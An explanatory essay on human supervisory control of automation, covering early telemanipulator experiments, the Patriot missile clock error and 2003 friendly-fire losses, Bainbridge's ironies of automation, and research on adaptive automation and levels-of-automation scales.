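In a later paper, Brooks and Sheridan saw no theoretical reason for master-slave control with force feedback to be faster than computer control, because the computer could copy the operator's best movement. In practice, the computer lost time calculating positions and paths and checking its sensors, and a single multiplication took 54 microseconds. People also adapted their movements as they went, while the computer followed more rigid paths. Faster computers could solve the problem of slow calculations, but adapting movements is harder because someone has to work out how the computer should do it.

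The same paper describes force-feedback master-slave control as slightly faster than supervisory control but more prone to error. The evidence on errors is weaker than this suggests. For tool retrieval, the 1979 report called the difference small and probably not statistically supportable. For digging, neither the computer-assisted runs nor the master-slave runs had any errors.

Computer help also introduced a new kind of mistake. In the sampling task, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm delivered the block to the wrong bucket. The computer had carried out the command correctly, so a better program for moving blocks would not have prevented the error.

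A second camera view helped with precise work, such as fitting a tool onto its pins, but made little difference to sampling and digging. In tool retrieval, people made more errors with two views than with one. Brooks and Sheridan suspected that operators had to reorient themselves each time they looked from one screen to the other.

All of these trials had a clear picture and no signal delay, although delay was the original reason for proposing supervisory control. Brooks had planned to test delays and slow pictures, but the equipment was not ready in time. He and Sheridan therefore regarded their results as the best case for manual control. Earlier experimenters had found that a delay could make manual work take at least four times as long, so Brooks and Sheridan had good reason to expect larger gains from computer help under those conditions.

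*Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research* (Doelling, 1981) reports that MIT researchers soon tested how operators worked with poor pictures. The video link carried 10,000 or 20,000 bits per second, while ordinary television needed about 47 million. Operators could trade off frame rate, resolution and shades of gray, and their choices varied with the task. They still managed to put pegs in holes and remove nuts. They used master-slave control, so the experiment did not measure how much a computer would have helped.

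Fatigue may also have mattered. People complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual trials, so Brooks gave them rests between runs. Nobody complained during the computer-assisted trials, so he ran them one after another without realizing it. He and Sheridan pointed out that they had not designed the experiment to measure fatigue, and proposed testing for it over longer periods.

### Taking control back from the computer

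If something unexpected happened while a program was running, the operator could pull on the master arm or joystick to take control. With a joystick this was simple, because the operator only commanded a new speed. With a master arm, the computer might have moved the slave far from the master's position. If the slave had started copying the master immediately, it would have jumped across the workspace.

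Making the master follow the slave all the time would have kept the two aligned, but some of the movements were too complicated for a person holding the master to follow. Brooks instead let any misalignment remain at takeover and had the computer remove it gradually. While the arms are out of line, moving the master may send the slave in an unexpected direction. Brooks and Sheridan cite the engineer Jean Vertut's finding that operators could compensate when the master was rotated 30 degrees from the slave, but performed much worse beyond 45 degrees. Removing the misalignment too quickly would also confuse the operator, because the slave would make movements that nobody had commanded.

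Brooks set the speed of the correction by trying different speeds on two subjects and asking them how each speed felt. He then gave the same two subjects a simulated emergency. The slave arm drew a random path on paper with a pen, and the subject had to take over if the pen entered a marked circle. The subject then steered the pen around an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as possible, and tried to hold it still for ten seconds at the end. Each subject did this three times with the master arm and three times with the joystick.

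Both subjects were about two seconds faster on average with the master arm, and they generally stayed closer to the best path. The largest deviations came just after takeover and at sharp corners. One subject strayed 7.2 inches from the path with the joystick. Brooks and Sheridan thought the equipment alone could not explain an error this large, and attributed part of it to reaction time.

The master arm was also steadier when the subjects tried to hold the pen still. Part of its advantage came from a fault in the joystick, which responded to the slightest pressure. Brooks later gave the joystick a dead zone, a small range of movement that had no effect, and some of the instability disappeared.

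The test measured how well people could steer after taking over. Because they knew which circle to watch and which path to follow, it did not measure how well they could recognize an unexpected problem and decide what to do about it. On the diagram, a person's advantage in unpredictable work depends on those two abilities.

### Predictability, difficulty and complexity

The largest gains from computer help came in the two most predictable tasks, the tool tasks, as one would expect from the diagram. But these were also the ones that required all six of the arm's movements, which made them especially slow with poor manual controls. The experiment therefore does not show whether the computer saved so much time because the tasks were predictable, because they were hard to do by hand, or for both reasons.

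To separate them, Brooks would have had to keep the task the same and vary only its predictability. For example, people could have removed the same nut from a known position, then from an unknown one, and then in trials where it sometimes stuck. Brooks did move the nut and valve during the study, to imitate the way a vehicle might come to rest beside its work. But he did not compare these trials with trials in a known position, and he describes no test in which the job itself changed without warning. The trials also compared only two degrees of automation on each task, manual control and one form of computer help, so they can't locate the frontier. That would require finding the point at which each arrangement begins to fail.

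Sheridan and Verplank had also predicted that computer help would be slower than manual control for simple tasks, because of the time spent on programming, and faster once a task was complex enough. Brooks could not test this directly. His programs were ready before the trials began, so the times did not include writing them, and he had no independent measure of complexity.

He tried to avoid the second problem by assuming that manual time rose linearly with complexity and calculating each task's complexity from its manual time. The nut and valve tasks ranked in one order with the joystick and in the opposite order with the switches. Changing the control does not change a task's complexity, so either the relationship was not linear or the scale was measuring something else. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction.

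Kazuo Tani ran a follow-up at MIT in 1980. As Doelling describes it, operators moved pegs between holes, turned a valve and traced a rectangle on a table that was still, moving, or moving while the computer corrected the arm for the motion. The correction greatly reduced the time for most of the work but made no noticeable difference to turning the valve. Because the tasks stayed the same across the three conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of movement, which Brooks's trials could not do. However, the table repeated a regular motion, while a vehicle in a current may drift irregularly.

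## How automation stops fitting when conditions change

In Kazuo Tani's experiment, a correction that worked at the start of a trial still worked at the end. Outside the laboratory, a machine can suit its work for years and then stop suiting it, although nobody has altered the machine. The diagram has no axis for time and cannot show this happening. The process runs as follows:

1. Designers make assumptions about the work, such as what the machine will encounter, how fast things will move and how long it will run.
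2. Engineers build the machine around those assumptions, which may take the form of a stored movement, a force limit, a list of categories or the length of a number in memory.
3. The surroundings change, or people put the machine to a new use.
4. The machine keeps following its instructions, which contain no check on whether the assumptions still hold.
5. The mismatch may stay hidden, especially if the machine's own readings rest on the same assumptions.
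6. A person has to notice it, work out what is wrong and take over in time.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. An Army Patriot air-defense battery was protecting the air base there but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

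Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected crews to run it for only a few hours at each site before moving it to avoid detection. In 1991 it stood in fixed positions and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

To follow a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and ignored everything outside a limited area around that point. The prediction needed the time in seconds, which the computer calculated from a clock that counted tenths of a second. It did its arithmetic with only 24 binary digits, so the conversion lost a little precision. The error grew in proportion to how long the computer had been running:

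| Continuous running time | Error in the time | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The shift also grew in proportion to the target's speed. By the same arithmetic, an hour of running would have moved the search area by only about 3 metres for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound. The flaw was present from the start, but its effect was small under the original conditions.

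On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would happen after 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. The officials did not calculate this, and they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. On 21 February they sent a warning about "very long run times" that gave no number of hours. At the time of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting its computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

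The crew had little chance of noticing the problem. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down, and the computer discarded the radar returns that would have exposed its error. But anyone who knew the running time could have calculated the error, so high task entropy does not explain this failure.

### The same entropy with a different mix of jobs

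The robot with four jobs shows the difference in numbers. Suppose it can do only the first job, opening valves, without help. Valves make up 70 per cent of the work, so the robot covers 70 per cent. Later most of the valves are open, and most of the work is scraping pipes:

| Job | Old share, p | New share, q | q log₂(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a valve | 70% | 10% | −0.28 |
| Removing a nut | 10% | 10% | 0 |
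| Taking a sample | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Scraping a pipe | 10% | 70% | 1.96 |

The entropy stays at 1.36 bits because Shannon's formula depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which job has which share. But the robot's coverage falls from 70 per cent to 10.

Another formula from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the new mix with the old one job by job:

D = Σ q log₂(q/p)

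The last column adds up to about 1.68 bits, the average evidence each new job provides that the new mix has replaced the old. Five jobs would provide about 8.4 bits, or odds of more than 300 to 1. A supervisor who kept a count and had this particular change in mind could therefore detect it quickly.

If the engineers gave a job a probability p of zero and it then appears even once, that proves the old list was wrong, and the divergence is infinite however rare the job is.

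The divergence measures how far the work has changed, but that change may not affect how much of the work the robot can do. A robot that could do all four jobs would cope with the same change of 1.68 bits. Coverage can also fall without any change in entropy. If a robot that could open valves but not handle pipes met only valves one day and only pipes the next, the entropy would be zero on both days, but coverage would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

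High entropy and a changed environment are therefore different problems. Engineers can prepare for a varied but stable mix of tasks by writing more routines. When the mix changes, someone must first notice the change, and the existing routines may be for the wrong tasks. The change is easy to notice if the robot stops at anything that is not a valve, but much harder if it applies its valve routine to whatever it finds and reports that it has finished.

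### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers usually expect an operator to notice when automation no longer fits the conditions. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the operator worse at noticing this. Her paper dealt mainly with industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

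Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the easy work that used to keep people in practice and leaves them the hardest cases. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. She pointed out that a skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

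Operators who take over from automation also need to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this.

If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator should prevail when the two disagree.

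The computer can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps the water at a set level will open the inlet valve further as the leak grows, and the level will stay normal. It will begin to fall only when the valve is fully open. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed that it needed more water each hour. Bainbridge said that automatic control can "camouflage" failure in this way, and recommended that it also monitor unusual movements in what it controls. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, although people often admire systems whose performance declines gradually.

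Training only partly helps, because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge suggested teaching general strategies and, where possible, letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

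Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and the studies she cited had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot didn't plan as far ahead in abnormal surroundings but planned further ahead when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it. Automation can therefore free people's attention for unexpected events, as well as weaken the skills they need to handle them.

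Her argument means that the person's ability in the diagram may depend on the degree of automation. Automating the predictable part of a job can make the person less able to handle the unpredictable part, so the frontier may be lower in the middle than a designer would expect from testing practised operators.

### Patriot's changing purpose

Patriot's later use in combat tested these ideas. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system from the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of its accidents. Patriot has two modes, which Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as at level 6.

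An engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many kinds of aircraft. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

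From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. These left too little time for the semi-automatic mode, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army considered it a success, but *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes a prolonged public dispute about how well it had worked. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. He and his colleagues later turned that paper into the 2005 report that reproduced Sheridan's diagram.

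The Army instead reduced the experience and training of its crews. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of loss. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that operators moved "by degrees" from controlling the system to supervising it, but procedures and training did not change to match.

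### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the task of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defense role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, at least eight of them successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

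The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the jet's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew sent an electronic signal that should have triggered an identifying reply from any friendly aircraft, received none, and fired. The jet's identification equipment had probably lost power without displaying a warning to the jet's crew. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

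On 2 April, Patriot crews shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to Central Command's explanation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command center, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. Each report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two launches. Batteries with similar equipment can make similar errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

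Hawley gives a different account, in which commanders wanted a second look before each shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a track for a missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard had changed the effect of a familiar order, and the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

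### Misclassification, changed conditions and supervision

The two losses had several causes, which call for different remedies. Misclassification was a weakness before the war. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley found that operational tests had also exposed classification errors, but that the Army had neither fully corrected them nor included them in operators' training.

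Changed conditions made the weakness more dangerous. Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the board called it a "poor match" for a war with nine missile engagements among some 41,000 friendly flights.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, this would happen about twice. With nine real missiles, two of the 11 alarms would be false, or 18 per cent. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, two of the 902 alarms would be false, or about 0.2 per cent. The system would be equally accurate in both wars and endanger the same number of aircraft, but a crew would have much less reason to trust an alarm in the war with nine missiles.

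Ranking these wars by Shannon's formula would be misleading, because it would imply that the Patriot crews' surroundings had become more predictable by 2003. Almost every object in the sky that year was a friendly aircraft, so the entropy of the mix was only about 0.003 bits, far lower than in a heavy missile attack.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had less information than the designers intended. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. They lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Even a very good crew would have found it hard to understand the wider situation.

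Supervision and training affected whether anyone would catch the error. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, but little about false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, quote the Army's inquiry, which criticized "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". They argue that the Army should have reanalyzed the operators' job when it changed Patriot's mission.

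Investigators did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. But excessive trust cannot be the whole explanation, because the British board concluded that a working reply from the Tornado's identification equipment would have prevented the attack, even with the same crew and training.

### Changes after the war

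After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The U.S. Army announced changes to hardware, software and tactics in 2004. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification, better links between air-defense systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warn against simply adding the incidents of 2003 to the training program, because the next war will bring different ones. Crews who rehearsed only those incidents would be familiar with more cases but could still meet one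 they had not practiced.

The Army rewrote the software and added a coordination center to give crews a fuller view of the airspace. Hawley reports that when the Army tested these changes, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. The test crews were poorly trained, so it is hard to judge the equipment from that result. A decade later, he credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong, adding checks to firing decisions and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and crews still had trouble in tests when events departed from the script.

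Hawley had opposed the automatic mode long before the accidents, so he was not a neutral observer. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about excessive trust and unsuitable procedures.

### Human error and the speed of missiles

Removing the machine from the decision would not have removed the danger, because people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. On the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes this partly to poor communications and a battle plan that had changed as events unfolded. Investigators found that the pilots acted appropriately given the information they had. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 seven days after its strike group entered the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How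 USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* examines the incident, which had many causes.

These cases don't show whether people or machines do better when conditions change. To find out, researchers would have to compare them in the same situations and count the errors people prevented as well as those they made. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human performance as a fault to eliminate, although procedures and automation would rarely work without people adapting them. The same flexibility can lead people to improvise good or bad solutions.

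Manual control was also too slow for ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that a large attack could overwhelm operators, and that supervising the system too closely could stop it from working in time. He objects to a mode that gave operators almost no opportunities to influence its decisions. Adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes during operation, is one proposed alternative to this all-or-nothing switch.

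The time available differs from one target to another. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley's 2007 review gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because its members had witness statements and studied the incident in detail, whereas Hawley mentions the time only in passing. A crew with working communications might have used a minute to ask whether a friendly aircraft was nearby, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the computer's answer.

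Bainbridge had considered the same problem in industrial plants. If a process could fail within seconds and without warning, she thought it needed a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. She thought engineers should not build such a process if they could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

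## Changing the level of automation with the task, and objections to a single scale

Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes differed mainly in whether a person or the computer decided to fire. In both, the radar found objects and the computer classified them. The diagram's horizontal axis shows how much of a job a machine does but not which parts, so it cannot show this kind of difference. Models published in 1999 and 2000 described the parts separately. Researchers had already proposed in the 1980s that the division of labor could change during the work. Critics argued that no scale of levels could describe such arrangements properly.

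### Four functions instead of one scale

Sheridan himself helped to split the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do any amount of each. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, apply the model to THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles:

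| Function | What it involves | The machine's part in THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detecting and tracking objects | High |
| Analysing information | Working out what they are and where they are going | High |
| Deciding | Choosing a response | High |
| Acting | Carrying out the response | Low |

A single number for THAAD would have to average these four. The same average might describe a system in which lookouts find and identify missiles by eye and a machine fires at whatever they mark. The two systems would need different crews and fail in different ways, but they would be at the same point on the diagram.

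Under the model's guidelines, designers could automate the first two functions heavily if the software was reliable. For decisions that put lives at risk, they should automate moderately and leave the final choice to a person.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a battlefield simulation in which Rovira and colleagues tested this advice. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the top three or naming the best. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

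When the aids were right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the list of facts did, and naming a single best pairing helped most. Recommendations also made decisions faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list. It fell further with the aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, probably because people had fewer chances to learn that it could be wrong. Operators given a list of facts still have to weigh the options, but they may stop doing so when given a recommendation. Providing only the list makes decisions somewhat slower, however, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have the extra time.

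Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had already separated the functions slightly differently. Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option. When the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and were more aware of the situation, but their performance improved only slightly.

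Their most surprising result was that a person and the computer did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. A designer therefore cannot assume that a position halfway along the axis will combine the strengths of both ends.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* reports a similar difficulty at the automated end. Twelve pilots flew a simulator, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. In one condition the computer found and identified each target and the pilot fired; in another the computer fired as well. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they fired the weapon themselves. Full automation relieved them of firing, but they still had to watch the weapon because the experimenter had told them to count the targets it destroyed correctly.

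*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 204 undergraduates from one university directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant judged which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved the conflict itself by moving one of the aircraft. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Participants who had been judging pairs were faster to resolve the conflicts that the computer missed.

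This fits the pattern that Griffiths and colleagues report from an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and others: as machines do more, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well from failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The pattern has exceptions. The 2025 experiment also changed both the function and the amount of automation, so it cannot show which change slowed people down.

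### Changing the division during the work

A fixed division of labor can give help at the wrong time. Pilots may have little to do while cruising, then have to reprogram the flight computer minutes before landing because air traffic control has changed the runway. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid this by changing the degree of automation during operation. Many drivers already do something similar by hand. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) points out that a driver who turns cruise control on and off changes the level in use several times in one journey, whatever level the manufacturer assigns to the car.

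An automatic system needs something to trigger the change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five kinds of trigger:

- Critical events. An aircraft might switch on all its defenses when an attack begins. This works only for events that designers have foreseen.
- The operator's performance. The system helps when performance drops below a threshold, but measuring the drop can take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes.
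- The operator's body. Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity respond faster, but nobody had shown by 2007 that such measures were reliable enough for rugged field use.
- A model of the operator. The system helps at the points where the model predicts difficulty, even for an individual who is coping well.
- A combination of these.

Most of these triggers respond to how busy or tired the operator is. None measures how unpredictable the task has become, although some later systems calculate entropy to do this. The level of automation, on the diagram's horizontal axis, may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the task's unpredictability, on the vertical axis.

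Designers must also decide who can change the level of automation. In an adaptive system the computer decides, and in an adaptable system the operator does. An adaptive system may leave the operator unsure what the computer will do next, while an adaptable one gives the operator another job at the busiest moment. For early systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the computer should either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. These options apply levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale to the decision about who does the work. The researchers describe both as leaving authority with the operator, but under the second, the computer takes over the task if the operator is too busy to answer.

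They also report an experiment on whether adapting the automation helps. Participants identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched for changes on a map. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the messages. Some runs had no automation. In others, a program took over target identification at a set point, or did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Before the program started, participants noticed about the same number of changes in all conditions. Afterwards, they noticed more with either form of automation than with none, and most with the adaptive form. Their workload was also lower with either form.

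In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) varied task complexity more directly. Twenty people drove a robot with a camera and screen through a mock apartment, as if visiting an older relative. They either steered it by hand or let it find its own way to a destination they chose, with the option to take over. In the simple task they found the resident, talked and returned, while in the complex task they made a series of checks, such as whether a tap was running.

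| Average result | Simple task, by hand | Simple task, automatic | Complex task, by hand | Complex task, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of success, out of 5 | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| People who finished every part, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that automation improved performance on the simple task and steering by hand improved it on the complex one. The ratings support this, but the number of people who finished does not. It was almost the same in the two modes, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the conclusion. The complex task was also longer rather than less predictable, so the reported reversal between tasks provides little evidence about task entropy.

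The participants' switching is more informative. Twelve of the 20 took back the steering, nine of them during the complex task. They did so when the robot got stuck, when they could not tell what it was doing, or when it stopped in slightly the wrong place. Six returned to automatic driving once they had solved the problem, and the other six kept switching back and forth until they finished.

### Does adapting help?

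Reviews of adaptive automation are mostly favorable. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, found that it generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the machine was doing. They had less evidence on how well operators recovered from failures. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and estimated that adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). Triggers based on the operator's state worked best and triggers based on performance worst, perhaps because operators disliked losing a task as soon as they made a mistake.

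Jessica Johnson also suggests that adapting helps more when a task's demands are more variable and unpredictable. This would connect the diagram's two axes, but the suggestion is based on comparing fields such as military aviation with simpler factory work, which also differ in many other ways. The estimates are best read as a rough guide, because they are approximate and the paper's reference list gives the wrong year for Endsley and Kaber's experiment.

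Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, explains why a good trigger for changing the level of automation does not guarantee that the change will help. A high heart-rate reading may come from overload, stress, surprise or a loose sensor. Even a correct forecast that a pilot will make a mistake if nothing changes does not show that the pilot will do better once automation increases. In one comparison that Vogl cites, heart-rate triggers caused more switches than performance triggers, and the benefits varied by task.

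In the air traffic experiment, when participants' workload rose above their own average, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the computer had missed. An adaptive system would give the computer more of the job when workload is high, which may be when the person is least able to catch the computer's failures. The results on trust were less consistent. In an earlier study by the same group, people whose trust rose became slower to step in, but in this one they stepped in more successfully.

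Switching also creates problems. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled robot arms remotely, either unaided, with fixed help or with help that adapted to their state. On the first task, average mental workload was 4.30 without help, 5.90 with fixed help and 6.20 with adaptive help. People who did not realize that control had shifted could work against the machine until they got used to it. Adaptive help was still less unpleasant than fixed help.

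A person and a machine can share control of a task instead of trading it back and forth. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, give the example of a driver and a car that both act on the steering wheel, so each can respond immediately to the other's force. They expect sharing to be safest where conditions can change quickly beyond what the designers planned for. Where there is time for an orderly handover, they think trading may be better, because the person can safely attend to something else. They admit that solid evidence for the advantages of sharing is lacking, partly because researchers have usually compared it with manual control and not with trading.

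### What counts as a higher level

Johnson and colleagues object to the assumption, shared by all these experiments, that one arrangement is more automated than another. A computer that collects options but doesn't choose among them still makes much of the decision if it leaves some out and the person has no other way of finding them. Whether it matters more that a computer starts an action or that it reports one depends on the action and who needs to know about it.

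Even where the order of the levels is clear, the steps between them may be unequal. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports an experiment in which 28 people controlled robots through brain signals at three levels of autonomy. Workload did not differ significantly between the first and second levels, but it was much lower at the third.

The word "autonomy" can also mean either self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-direction, freedom from outside control. A robot that can do every part of a job but starts only on a person's orders is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. It might score six on a ten-point scale, but that number would describe neither its self-sufficiency nor its self-direction.

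Johnson and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. Almost any machine is therefore fully autonomous at a small enough task. Their example is the Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars. A car that completed the course was fully autonomous on that course but could not have gone out for groceries. Some cars that failed could follow a road but not deal with traffic, and they would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road.

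This objection affects both of the diagram's axes. Removing traffic from the task makes it more predictable and increases the share that the car can do. The car therefore moves down and to the right on the diagram, although nobody has improved it. Anyone who reports that the frontier has advanced must show that the task has stayed the same.

Their last main objection is that people and machines seldom just divide a job between them. Suppose a computer collects options and waits until someone asks it to choose. Letting it choose without waiting would count as a higher level of automation, but the scale would not reflect that the person could no longer see the options or influence the choice. Johnson and colleagues propose listing what each party needs from the other at every step. The person may need to know the computer's reasons and confidence, and the computer may need the person's preferences.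 Some of this help is optional, like telling a colleague that you are running late, but they think it is what separates great teams from good ones.

The article supports this method with a worked example but no experiment. The method also depends on foresight, as automation does, because designers can list only the needs they think of. Its advantage over the levels is that designers consider how a change will affect the other party's work, rather than only naming the change.

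### Sheridan's answers

Sheridan had conceded part of this before the critics wrote, remarking in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". The original table covered only a single step in a decision. The four-function model, from the same year, addresses the complaint that the scale lumps different activities together, but not the complaint about interdependence, because it still treats each function as something to allocate.

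Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, then aimed to separate terms that researchers had been conflating. The paper came out shortly after Johnson and colleagues' article, but its identifier dates from 2010, so it was probably not written in reply. One distinction is between the level of automation and the authority to change it. Cruise control, for example, has a high level of automation for speed control because it manages the car's speed entirely by itself, but only the driver has the authority to decide when to switch it on.

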